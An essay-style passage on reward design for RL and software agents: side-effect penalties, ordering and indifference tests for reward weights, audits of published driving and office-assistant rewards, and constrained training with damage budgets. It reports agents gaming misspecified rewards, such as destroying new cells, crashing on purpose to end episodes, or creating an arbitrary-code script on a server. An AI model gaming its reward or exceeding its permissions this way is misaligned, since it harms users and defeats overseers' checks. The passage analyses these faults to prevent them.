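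| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty improved the results in the green column, but it also taught the agents to destroy new yellow cells, because each one counted as a departure from the starting state. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant. At the highest penalty, the agents did little damage because they hardly acted. In a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to the green patterns.

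*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, derived from a network that compressed the agent's view into one number. On a building task with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. On three tasks without spawners, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the side effects of the agent with no penalty, and it earned less reward on the second. The agent trained with the crude starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on two of those three tasks, where nothing moved by itself, but it usually earned no reward with spawners. The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on.

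### Side effects of software agents

Researchers still use the tests and formulas from these experiments. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives agents written descriptions of five gridworlds that leave out the hidden scores, and adds text versions of the same problems, such as a database migration. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to agents that observe only part of their world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and measure how much those scores differ between an action and a safe default.

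For office software, evaluators can often avoid the baseline problem because the log shows who made each change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts only the agent's own unauthorised changes, which excludes a colleague's deletions without the need to simulate an idle agent. This method ignores reading, so looking at a confidential file doesn't count as damage. Sending a permitted reply twice apparently wouldn't count either, because the method compares the set of changes made with the set of permitted ones. The setting also affects the score. Agents made unauthorised changes in 9.4% of runs when the target was isolated, but in about 21% to 22% when it belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another program. A test store containing only isolated records could therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

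Many benchmarks don't check for side effects. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) says that its automatic checks only establish that the requested result exists, so its researchers went through every state-changing request in 5,825 runs. In one run, the agent created two problem records when the user had asked for one, and the run still passed the checks. On 12 tasks, the most frequent change by one kind of agent was to create a script that can run any code on the server with the account's privileges. A measure of lost options would score this change 0 because it destroys nothing, but a measure that also counts gains in ability might catch it.

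Other recent work tries to measure how hard a change is to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be made up for only with some loss, and those that can't be made up for at all. *POLAR* (2026) turns a similar classification into numbers. It starts from a snapshot of the system after the agent's actions and searches backwards for a way to undo them. If the full weight is 1, an action with an exact inverse scores 1, and an action whose remedy involves a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7. An action whose remedy works only under some condition, such as a refund within 24 hours, scores 1 while the condition holds and 0 afterwards. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score 0.

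This is a practical version of reachability, but someone has to write down in advance which tool undoes which. Its scale also runs opposite to the damage axis, with 1 as the best score. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which rates how well an agent cleans up after harm, also gives higher scores for less damage. It gives 5 for breaking nothing valuable and 1 for severe unnecessary damage, and rates efficiency separately.

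### General measures and lists of forbidden damage

The alternative to a general measure is a list of things the agent must not do. For the file store, the two would treat some events very differently:

| Event | List that forbids deleting other files | Relative reachability within the store |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a contract that has no backup | Damage | Damage |
| The agent deletes a file that anyone can restore | Damage | Little or none |
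| The agent overwrites the only key to an encrypted archive | Missed | Damage |
| The agent emails a contract to a stranger | Missed | Missed |
| The agent deletes duplicates, as the user asked | No damage | Damage, if nobody can restore them |

A list is easy to check and to dispute, but it covers only what its writer thought of. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this point about scoring guides written before the task, which can't cover every way an agent may go wrong, such as adding unrequested items to a shopping cart. It recommends checking the finished run separately for side effects and deducting points according to their severity.

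A general measure can detect the overwritten key, but not harm that leaves every option open. The emailed contract is still in the store, where everything that was possible before is still possible. To detect the leak, the measure would need a model that includes what strangers know. It also doesn't separate intended changes from side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which requires broken eggs, and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty. That may produce the right behaviour, but the log would contain a damage entry for every omelette. An auditor can avoid this by removing authorised changes before calculating damage.

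Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, so losing a hundred drafts can count for more than losing one signed contract. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, but people would have to supply the weights. The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical. With only 20 files, each either present or deleted, there are about a million states and a trillion pairs of states to compare.

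An office agent should probably use both, with rules to check for permitted and forbidden changes and a reversibility score for everything else. The two results need separate fields because a forbidden change that is easy to undo calls for a different response from a permitted change that nobody can undo.

### Correcting old damage scores

All these measures have known faults, so a company should expect to replace the one it uses. Suppose it scored the job with the 150 missing files against the starting state and later decides this was unfair to the agent. If it kept the starting snapshot and a list of every deletion, with the time and the person or program responsible, it can recalculate the damage as 0.025 instead of 0.075. To get 0.005, it also needs to know what the nightly clean-up would have removed.

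It can do none of this with only the total. Keeping the damage score separate at least shows which entries need correcting, but 0.075 by itself doesn't show how many of the files the colleague deleted.

The events also need enough detail to support measures that nobody has thought of yet. For a reversibility score, the log has to record whether a backup or refund was available at the time, because it may have expired before anyone recalculates. If someone later restores the files, as happened with the family photographs, the restoration should be a new event with its own date, because overwriting the old entry would hide that the files were missing for a while.

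Rescoring corrects the recorded scores but doesn't change the agent's behavior, so an agent that learned to destroy yellow cells under a faulty penalty will keep doing so until someone retrains it. Wainwright and Eckersley advise against using the same side-effect measure for training and testing, because the agent would adapt to that measure without learning to avoid side effects in general. A company that trains on one damage score should therefore use a different one for its audits.

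## Testing a set of weights before training

A damage score needs a weight before it can go into a total. Designers usually judge their weights by training an agent and watching what it does, which is slow and can be dangerous if the agent is able to delete files. They can also check a scoring rule without an agent, by making up a few episodes and calculating their totals. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Two of them directly test how much damage a success can outweigh in the total.

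### The ordering test

The simpler check compares two episodes:

1. Choose two episodes that everyone affected would rank the same way.
2. Calculate both totals.
3. If the worse episode's total is equal or higher, the rule is faulty.

For the file store, the obvious pair to compare is the harmless failure T and the destructive success S. The original weights fail the test because they give these two the same score. A damage weight of 2 gives T the same score as R, the success that lost half the other files, so it also fails if everyone agrees that R is worse than T.

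One failed pair is enough to prove that the rule has a fault, but a rule can pass many pairs and still have one. Knox and colleagues add that a failure doesn't show how serious the fault is, unless people strongly prefer the episode with the lower total. So it makes sense to start with pairs where people have a strong preference.

Some pairs expose faults that no weights can fix. If progress is the share of the route covered, a ride service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Yet Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Similarly, an agent that leaves every file store half tidy gets the same average progress as one that finishes half its jobs and never starts the rest. A company that prefers the second agent has to change how it scores progress.

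Finding pairs that reveal faults is harder. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automates part of the search by choosing driving situations for the designer to consider next. In simulations where the researchers knew the true weights, this led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by their apparent difficulty. One useful situation was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the designed reward caused a crash. An auditor who tests only dramatic cases could miss faults like this.

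*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison beyond single pairs, with a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of episodes. According to the paper, the result may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

### The indifference test

A rule can rank every pair of episodes sensibly and still favour a reckless gamble. The second check looks for this with three episodes: doing nothing, succeeding, and causing damage. Write G for an episode's total and p for the probability of success. The test finds the p at which acting and not acting score the same, which must exist if the totals obey the continuity axiom:

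G(inaction) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(damage)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(inaction) − G(damage)) / (G(success) − G(damage))

The indifference point, 1 − p, is the highest risk of damage at which acting scores at least as well as doing nothing. The designer compares it with the highest risk that the people affected would accept. If p is negative, damage scores higher than doing nothing, so the rule has already failed the ordering test.

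In the file store, ignoring cost, a damage weight of w gives p = 1 − 1/w, so the rule accepts up to a 1/w chance of total loss, as before. A weight of 3 ranked all five episodes sensibly, but with that weight the rule accepts a method that wipes out one store in three. If the method destroys only half the other files, the accepted probability doubles to 2/w.

The same calculation can also find the weight that matches an acceptable risk. If progress has a weight of 1, a company willing to risk one total loss in 10,000 jobs needs a damage weight of 10,000. If that weight seems absurdly large, the company can reconsider either the weight or the risk it is willing to accept.

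Driving gives a similar surprise. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 point, spread evenly along the route, and a crash costs 10 points. A car that crashes halfway gets 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, and a parked car gets 0. Then p = 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. Knox and colleagues convert such a probability into a distance:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and 0.5 is the half trip that ended in the crash. The example gives 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 trips, or 100 km, so a penalty worth ten trips makes one crash per 100 km acceptable. With this kind of reward, the distance between crashes is the penalty multiplied by the trip length, so a designer who wants 100,000 km between crashes needs a penalty of 10,000.

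### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time steps and conditions for ending an episode, so they usually got help from the papers' authors. A collision seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine to test.

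Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway through its drive than to one that stays parked. The table shows three of those seven and then the two that passed the ordering test.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Km per crash accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Fails ordering test |
| Driving learned partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | Fails ordering test |
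| Planning manoeuvres and motion | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | Fails ordering test |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |

The rule in the first row gives one point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that causes total damage. The second deducts 100 points for hitting another vehicle but gives 600 points a second for driving at 60 km/h, so a sixth of a second at that speed offsets the collision. The third deducts so many points when a car isn't moving at the desired speed that crashing scores better than waiting.

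The two rules that passed the ordering test still allowed very high crash rates. As a benchmark, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. The strictest of the nine rules, for driving through a crowd, allowed about 2,000 times that rate. By these figures, the drunk teenager crashes roughly once per 2,000 km, so the invented reward above, which allows one crash per 100 km, would allow about 20 times as many.

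These are estimates, because the researchers had to assume some speeds and trip lengths and ignored discounting. One of the seven failures came from a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-road safety standards. Their appendix also wrongly gives the crash total for the crowd task as −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure produces their published result of 1.02 km.

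The result also depends on how "inaction" is defined. In the crowd task, the parked car loses 120 points by waiting out the two-minute time limit. If inaction meant staying at home and scored 0, the rule would never favour driving, because even a perfect drive loses 31 points. An auditor should state whether inaction means never starting the job or starting it and then waiting.

None of this changes the main result much, because a different speed or trip length would not reverse a gap as wide as 501 against 0. However, the papers date from 2020 or earlier and describe research projects, so they are weak evidence about cars now on the road.

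### Heavy penalties and agents that won't move

One practical reason to keep penalties low is that an untrained agent crashes often. If the penalty for crashing is high, moving scores worse than staying still, so the agent learns to stop moving. It then gets no practice and never improves. In the file store, an agent that starts out destroying one store in five would score higher than an inactive one only if the damage weight were below 5.

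Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the goal with the teaching method. The weight that lets an agent practise has to rise as the agent improves, but the true reward describes what people want, which stays the same. Any leniency therefore belongs in a separate, temporary training aid. The designer fixes the true weight first, then starts training with a smaller one and raises it step by step to the true value. MacGlashan and colleagues did much the same with their walking robot's penalty for falling. A better starting policy also helps, because an agent that rarely crashes can earn a positive return under a heavy penalty.

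I find this reply convincing as a rule for keeping records, since the company always reports results under the true weight. I'm less sure that it solves the learning problem for driving, which Knox and colleagues leave for future research to demonstrate.

Penalties can also teach an agent to crash on purpose. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, the documentation for a highway-driving simulator, forbids negative rewards because an agent that expects to keep losing points may prefer to end the episode early with a collision. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points per step and 1 point for a crash, and a safe trip takes 50 steps. Crashing on the first step scores −1.1, while the safe trip scores −5. The ordering test catches this fault only if it compares the safe trip with a crash in the first 40 steps, because a later crash scores worse than the safe trip.

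To fix this, the simulator rescales rewards to between 0 and 1. Its documentation justifies this by stating that shifting all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but that isn't true in general when a crash can end the episode. In the example, adding 0.1 to every step changes the totals to −1 for the crash and 0 for the safe trip, which reverses their order. The tests should therefore use the rewards the agent receives after any rescaling.

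### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the agent behaved satisfactorily.

Weights chosen this way may suit only the conditions in which the team tuned them, because they depend on the learning algorithm, the test environment and how long the agent trained before someone checked it. If the team later compares several algorithms, the one it used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

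Suppose the company trains its filing agent with a damage weight of 1, sees it delete files, and raises the weight to 2. The deletions stop. This shows only that deleting files didn't raise that agent's reward in those stores. A one-in-two chance of total loss is still acceptable under the rule, and a faster agent might find a shortcut that makes the gamble worthwhile.

Knox and colleagues consider two uses of trial and error legitimate: tuning a separate training aid, and correcting the true reward when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted. At the time, the researchers knew of no study of the wider practice's effects. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies this cycle of trial and error, which language models now partly automate.

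*SUN* (2026), a system for training robots, uses a language model to adjust the reward weights for each stage of a task while the robot is learning. The model is instructed not to add or redefine reward terms, to put completing the stage first, and to improve efficiency only when that doesn't compromise higher priorities. This can count as tuning a training aid, provided that developers judge the finished robot by a separate, fixed measure. A developer could also run both tests automatically on each new set of weights and reject any set that fails.

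### Auditing a weight table from 2026

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a plan for training an office assistant that works with email, documents and spreadsheets. The main reward is a weighted sum:

| Component | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.40 | Whether the assistant completed the task |
| Quality | 0.25 | A language model's rating of the output |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | −0.02 for each step beyond the optimum |
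| Safety | 0.15 | 1 if there was no unsafe action, otherwise 0 |
| User | 0.05 | Thumbs up or down, when available |

Under the table alone, with no wasted steps and no user feedback, a perfect, safe success scores 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.80. The same success with an unsafe action scores 0.65, and doing nothing scores 0.15 for safety. The table fails the ordering test because the unsafe success scores 0.50 more than doing nothing.

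For tables like this, the indifference test gives the accepted risk as the weight that success earns divided by the weight on safety, here 0.65/0.15, or about 4.3. A result above 1 means that the rule favours acting even when damage is certain. Roitman sets a target of fewer than one serious violation per 1,000 tasks. Lowering the accepted risk to one in 1,000 with the other weights unchanged would require a safety weight of 650.

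But the table doesn't show all of the plan's safeguards. The training environment blocks certain actions and gives them a reward of −1. These include deleting files permanently, changing permissions on shared resources, acting on more than 100 items at once, and emailing outsiders without the user's confirmation. Four lesser faults each reduce the reward by between 0.15 and 0.30. For example, the assistant loses 0.15 for making an irreversible change without first stating its intention.

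If the −1 is added to the other scores, a completed task with one forbidden attempt gets 0.65 − 1 = −0.35, which is below the 0.15 for inaction, so the ordering is now right. The indifference test gives p = 0.50/1.15, or about 0.43, so the rule would still allow a forbidden attempt in 57% of tasks. Most of the protection therefore comes from the environment, which blocks these attempts before they can do damage. An assistant trained with these rewards would be a serious risk if it then worked without the block.

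The original problem remains for other harm. A task completed with an unannounced irreversible change still scores at least 0.50, even if the assistant also loses its safety score. Overwriting correct figures in a spreadsheet is on neither list, so it lowers the total by at most the 0.15 for safety, apart from any effect on the task and quality scores.

The plan also gives small rewards along the way as training aids, including 0.05 for each successful request to an application. If training simply adds these to the total, 20 successful requests offset one forbidden attempt. The small rewards can also reverse the order of two harmless episodes. A clean success with five requests scores 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05. An assistant that makes 50 different requests and achieves nothing gets 2.50 for the requests and 0.15 for safety, and loses about 0.14 for wasted steps, for a total of about 2.5. The ordering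 test therefore has to include the training aids as well as the main table.

The reward for Roitman's second example, a research assistant, has no safety component. Deleting a dataset would not lower the assistant's reward unless it spoiled the report, though the assistant's code runs in an isolated environment.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, also uses a weighted sum as its score, but gives the largest weight to a safe outcome. When the user's own request is harmful, the weights are 0.7 for a safe outcome and 0.3 for recognising the danger. A safe run scores at least 0.7 and an unsafe one at most 0.3, so safe runs always rank higher. Even so, a dominant safety weight doesn't guarantee a low accepted risk. A rule that gave 0.7 to safety and 0.15 to completing the task would accept damage in 0.15/0.7, or about 21%, of attempts.

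### Deriving weights from preferences

A designer can ask people about the trade-offs and calculate the weights from their answers, instead of guessing weights and testing them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every axis in money, so that the scores can be added without further weights. Some of the prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million for decisions about small risks of death.

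Suppose the company values a completed filing job at $200 and the loss of a client's whole store at $1 million. The damage weight is then 5,000, and the accepted risk is one in 5,000. If the manager finds that risk shocking, the price of a lost store is probably too low, perhaps because it omits the business of other clients who would leave after hearing about the loss. Prices are harder to find for other axes. Knox and colleagues point out that even the penalties for breaking traffic laws are a mix of fines, lost time and possibly prison.

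*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designed reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. If the company chose its weights using stores that contained only drafts, the weights are weak evidence of what it wants for signed contracts. The method infers which true objectives could explain the designer's choice, and the agent then plans cautiously in new environments where those objectives conflict. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects from a badly specified reward.

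Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, ask people to choose between invented episodes. Their method starts with all the weights that might be right, which they call the feasible region, and each answer removes the weights that disagree with it. With only progress and damage, the process might run as follows:

| Is a finished job worth losing this share of the other files? | Answer | Possible damage weights |
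|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | No | Above 10 |
| 1/1,000 | Yes | 10 to 1,000 |
| 1/100 | No | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1/300 | Yes | 100 to 300 |

After four answers, the company knows that its accepted risk of total loss is between one in 300 and one in 100. It can record this range instead of claiming to know an exact weight.

With more axes, the calculation uses the difference between the two episodes on each axis. If the person prefers episode A to episode B, the remaining weights w must satisfy

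w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ) ≥ 0

where a and b are the two episodes' scores, with signs chosen so that larger is better. Each answer cuts the region with a flat boundary. The method puts the cut through a central point, so that either answer removes a substantial part. It can do this because it makes up the episodes to fit the cut it needs, rather than searching a log for a suitable pair. It can also round the numbers to make the question easier to understand.

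The number of questions grows in proportion to n × log(nR/ε), where n is the number of axes, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, extra precision takes few additional questions, and safety weights need a lot of precision. If damage matters 1,000 times as much as progress and the larger weight is set to 1, the progress weight is 0.001. An error of 0.001 could double the progress weight or reduce it to zero.

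Shi and Knox report no experiments with this method, and its weights apply only to linear rewards, so they cannot select compromises in a dent of the Pareto front. One wrong answer can also permanently rule out the true weights. No later answer will contradict the mistake, because either answer to each later question fits some of the remaining weights. The company should therefore hold back a few questions, including an ordering test and an indifference test, and use them to check the final weights.

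I would also be careful with the framework's earlier step of choosing the axes. This step may replace an outcome with its causes to avoid redundancy and reduce the amount of measurement. For the file store, this could mean counting deletion commands instead of lost files, even though a single command can delete a whole store.

Many current systems use a neural network to learn a reward function from people's preferences, and the network has no short list of weights to inspect. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate such a function fully without already knowing the true reward. But both tests need only total rewards, so an auditor can have the network score a destructive success, a clean success and a harmless failure, then calculate how much risk the reward function favors taking.

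## Limiting damage with a constraint

A company that knows how much damage it will accept doesn't have to convert that into a weight. It can set the limit directly and leave the weight to the training algorithm. The problem then becomes

maximise E[goal progress] subject to E[damage] ≤ d

where E means the average over many episodes and d is the damage budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process, and it can have several budgets at once. A company could allow an average loss of 0.1% of the other files and, separately, one unauthorised email per 1,000 jobs, without ever deciding how many files an email is worth.

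### Why a budget can be easier to state than a weight

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers set the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be worthwhile. With a constraint, the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

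Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that designers should specify safety separately from task performance. Nobody can work out the right trade-off from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. The indifference test only partly solves this problem. It gives the highest risk acceptable under a given weight, but how often the agent actually causes damage also depends on which methods it discovers.

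Ray and colleagues also point out that a fixed trade-off doesn't guarantee safety during training, even if the finished agent is safe. They expect limits to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is little help with another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

Critics object that somebody still has to define the damage, so a constraint only moves the difficulty. Ray and colleagues reply that a damage measure can be learned from human judgements, just as a reward can. That is true, but a learned measure can also have gaps, and a budget does not limit harm that the measure misses.

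A budget also behaves differently from a weight when technology improves. In the earlier example, the fast method has a 0.0002 risk of losing everything and the careful one has half that risk, so a budget of one total loss per 10,000 jobs allows only the careful method. If better software cuts both risks to a tenth, both methods fit the budget and the company gets the fast one, because the constraint doesn't reward being safer than required. Ray and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since beyond some point a lower damage score no longer makes a system usefully safer. Whether it is an advantage for the company depends on how the budget was set. If one in 10,000 was just the best anyone could do last year, the company should lower the budget as the risks fall.

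### The Lagrangian method

The commonest way to train under a constraint is the Lagrangian method. It moves the constraint into the objective, multiplied by a number λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = E[goal progress] − λ × (E[damage] − d)

We adjust the policy π to maximize L and λ to minimize it, but λ can't go below zero. If average damage exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so a policy that stays over budget eventually has a lower L than one within it. If average damage is below the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it depends only on progress.

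In practice, training alternates between the two adjustments:

1. Start with a small λ, often zero.
2. Run a batch of episodes and measure average progress and average damage.
3. Change the policy a little to increase progress − λ × damage. (The term λ × d is the same for every policy, so it drops out.)
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average damage − d)), where η is a small step size.
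5. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is ordinary training on a weighted sum, with λ as the damage weight, but step 4 raises λ when damage exceeds the budget and lowers it when damage is below the budget.

Suppose the damage budget is 0.1, cost doesn't matter, and the agent knows only two ways to tidy a file store: careful partial work (Q, with progress of 0.6 and no damage) and destructive success (S, with progress and damage both 1). If it chooses S in a fraction q of episodes, average progress is 0.6 + 0.4q and average damage is q. The best policy within the budget therefore chooses S in one episode out of ten, which raises average progress from 0.60 to 0.64.

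The matching multiplier is 0.4, because Q then scores 0.6 and S scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Below 0.4 the agent would always choose S, and above it, always Q. The multiplier is also the rate at which progress increases with the budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 would add 0.004 of progress.

The multiplier depends on the agent's options, so it is a poor guide to what the company values. If the agent also discovers R, which finishes the job but loses half the other files, the best policy chooses R in 20% of episodes and the multiplier doubles to 0.8, although the budget hasn't changed. Both multipliers would fail the ordering test, since a destructive success would score well above a harmless failure. A developer should log the final multiplier with the budget and the training environment, and shouldn't reuse it as a fixed weight elsewhere.

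### Oscillation and overshoot

The alternation can go wrong even in this tiny example. Suppose the agent switches at once to whichever method scores higher, chooses Q in a tie, and uses the same method for a whole batch. With a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero, training goes like this:

| Batch | λ before | Method | Damage | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | S | 1 | 0.09 |
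| 5 | 0.36 | S | 1 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.45 | Q | 0 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 0.40 | Q | 0 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.39 | S | 1 | 0.48 |
| 13 | 0.48 | Q | 0 | 0.47 |

The agent destroys every store in the first five batches, while the multiplier is still too low. After that, it does so in one batch out of ten. Averaged over training, this is the right mixture of behaviors, but no single version of the agent produces it. A developer who stops training after batch 20 gets an agent that never destroys a store, while one who stops just before batch 22 gets an agent that destroys every store.

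A real neural network changes more gradually, but *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes weak enforcement of limits and unstable oscillation as common faults of Lagrangian and penalty methods. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed updating the multiplier with a PID controller, a technique from engineering. The ordinary update responds only to the excess damage that has built up over time. The PID version also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, so the multiplier can rise before much damage has accumulated and can stop rising sooner.

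In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured overshoot in simulated robots by averaging the damage above the budget over all of training and dividing it by the budget. On the easiest level of their tasks, the PID version overshot less than the ordinary method on every task where either one overshot. A third method, P3O, learned fastest on average but overshot most on seven of the eight tasks. On a task where a humanoid robot had to keep below a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. It still met the limit by the end of training, so a table of final results would not show the overshoot.

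If an agent learns on clients' files, its developers should report the damage during training as well as the final score. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average damage per training step, though they acknowledge that this average doesn't show whether the damage was steady or varied wildly.

### What an average budget permits

In the two-method example, the policy that meets the budget exactly still wipes out one store in ten. The budget limits only the average damage, which would be the same if the policy lost a tenth of the other files in every episode.

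Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, make the same criticism, that an expected total treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. There are stricter kinds of limit, and they give different answers for Q and S:

| Limit | Largest share of S | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage of at most 0.1 | 10% | 0.640 |
| At most 1% of episodes with damage above 0.1 | 1% | 0.604 |
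| Average damage of at most 0.1 in the worst tenth of episodes | 1% | 0.604 |
| Damage of at most 0.1 in every episode | 0% | 0.600 |

In this example, the strictest limit costs only 0.04 of progress, which seems a small price for never losing a store.

The second row is a chance constraint, which limits how many episodes exceed the threshold but not how far they exceed it. If R were also available, the agent would therefore have no reason to lose half a store instead of a whole one. The third row limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share of outcomes. Under this limit, the agent could play R twice as often as S because each R does half the damage.

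CVaR is easy to miscalculate from a log. Eckel and colleagues define it as the average of all outcomes at or above a cut-off, which works when damage varies smoothly. But suppose that 99 of 100 episodes did no damage and one destroyed everything, scoring 1. The cut-off for the worst tenth is then zero, so the formula averages all 100 episodes and gives 0.01. Sorting the episodes by damage and averaging the worst ten gives the intended figure of 0.1.

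Designers can also limit the expected damage at each step. This stops an agent from using its whole allowance on one disastrous action, but small risks accumulate over a long job. If each command has a 0.1% chance of destroying the store, an agent that issues 500 commands destroys it about 39% of the time.

Eckel and colleagues propose monitoring training by measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode's length. In their example, two robots spend a similar number of steps in a forbidden zone, but one stays there for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They consider the second robot's pattern less harmful and more informative, since it explores the boundary. The measure makes sense for speeding or overheating, but it would be misleading for a file store, where a single command can do all the damage in one step.

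The strictest limit is a budget of zero. Because damage can't be negative, an average of zero means that damage practically never happens, so there is no longer a difference between limiting the average and limiting each episode. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues for a zero budget where damage is catastrophic, since no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. But the Lagrangian method works poorly with a zero budget. Average damage can never fall below zero, so the multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time. If it rises too high, the agent becomes too cautious, and the multiplier can't come back down.

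Limits just above zero are hard to enforce and check. If one episode in 10,000 ends in a total loss and each batch has 100 episodes, about 99% of batches contain no total loss, so the multiplier drifts down for long periods and then jumps. An auditor needs about 30,000 episodes without a total loss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

### Results on simulated robots

Safety Gym's robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, each step with any unsafe contact added 1 to the damage, and the budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. Knocking a vase counted the same as hitting a moving obstacle, so the damage axis was itself a weighted sum. The simulator also reports each kind of contact separately, so users can set a limit for each.

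The table shows their averages over 18 environments, with three training runs in each. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms, and every figure is relative to PPO without a constraint.

| Algorithm | Task return | Damage above budget | Damage rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
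| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Adding a multiplier to PPO removed 97% of the excess damage but also about three quarters of the task return. With a four-legged robot, the return fell to zero. CPO, which is designed to keep every update within the limit, did much better on the task but left more than half of the excess damage.

CRAX, a newer and much faster simulator, lets researchers compare a multiplier directly with a fixed weight. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually with ten runs each. They called a method safe on a task if its average damage stayed below 25. The last column shows on how many of the 24 task levels each method earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

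| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO, fixed deduction for damage | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

The fixed deduction was safe on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the hardest, while the multiplier was safe on all of the hardest. A larger deduction might have done better on the hard tasks, but finding it would have required a search. The multiplier earned the best safe reward far less often than P3O, which increases its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, and FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy.

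The rewards are less reliable than the safety results. On a box-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the rewards of the two multiplier methods and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three runs and 22% with five, so small differences in studies of that size mean little.

Tomilin and colleagues also tested budgets of 15 and 35. The ordinary multiplier method adapted to both, but tightening the budget by 10 lowered reward much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. A company can run the same kind of comparison before setting a limit, to see how much the limit would reduce reward.

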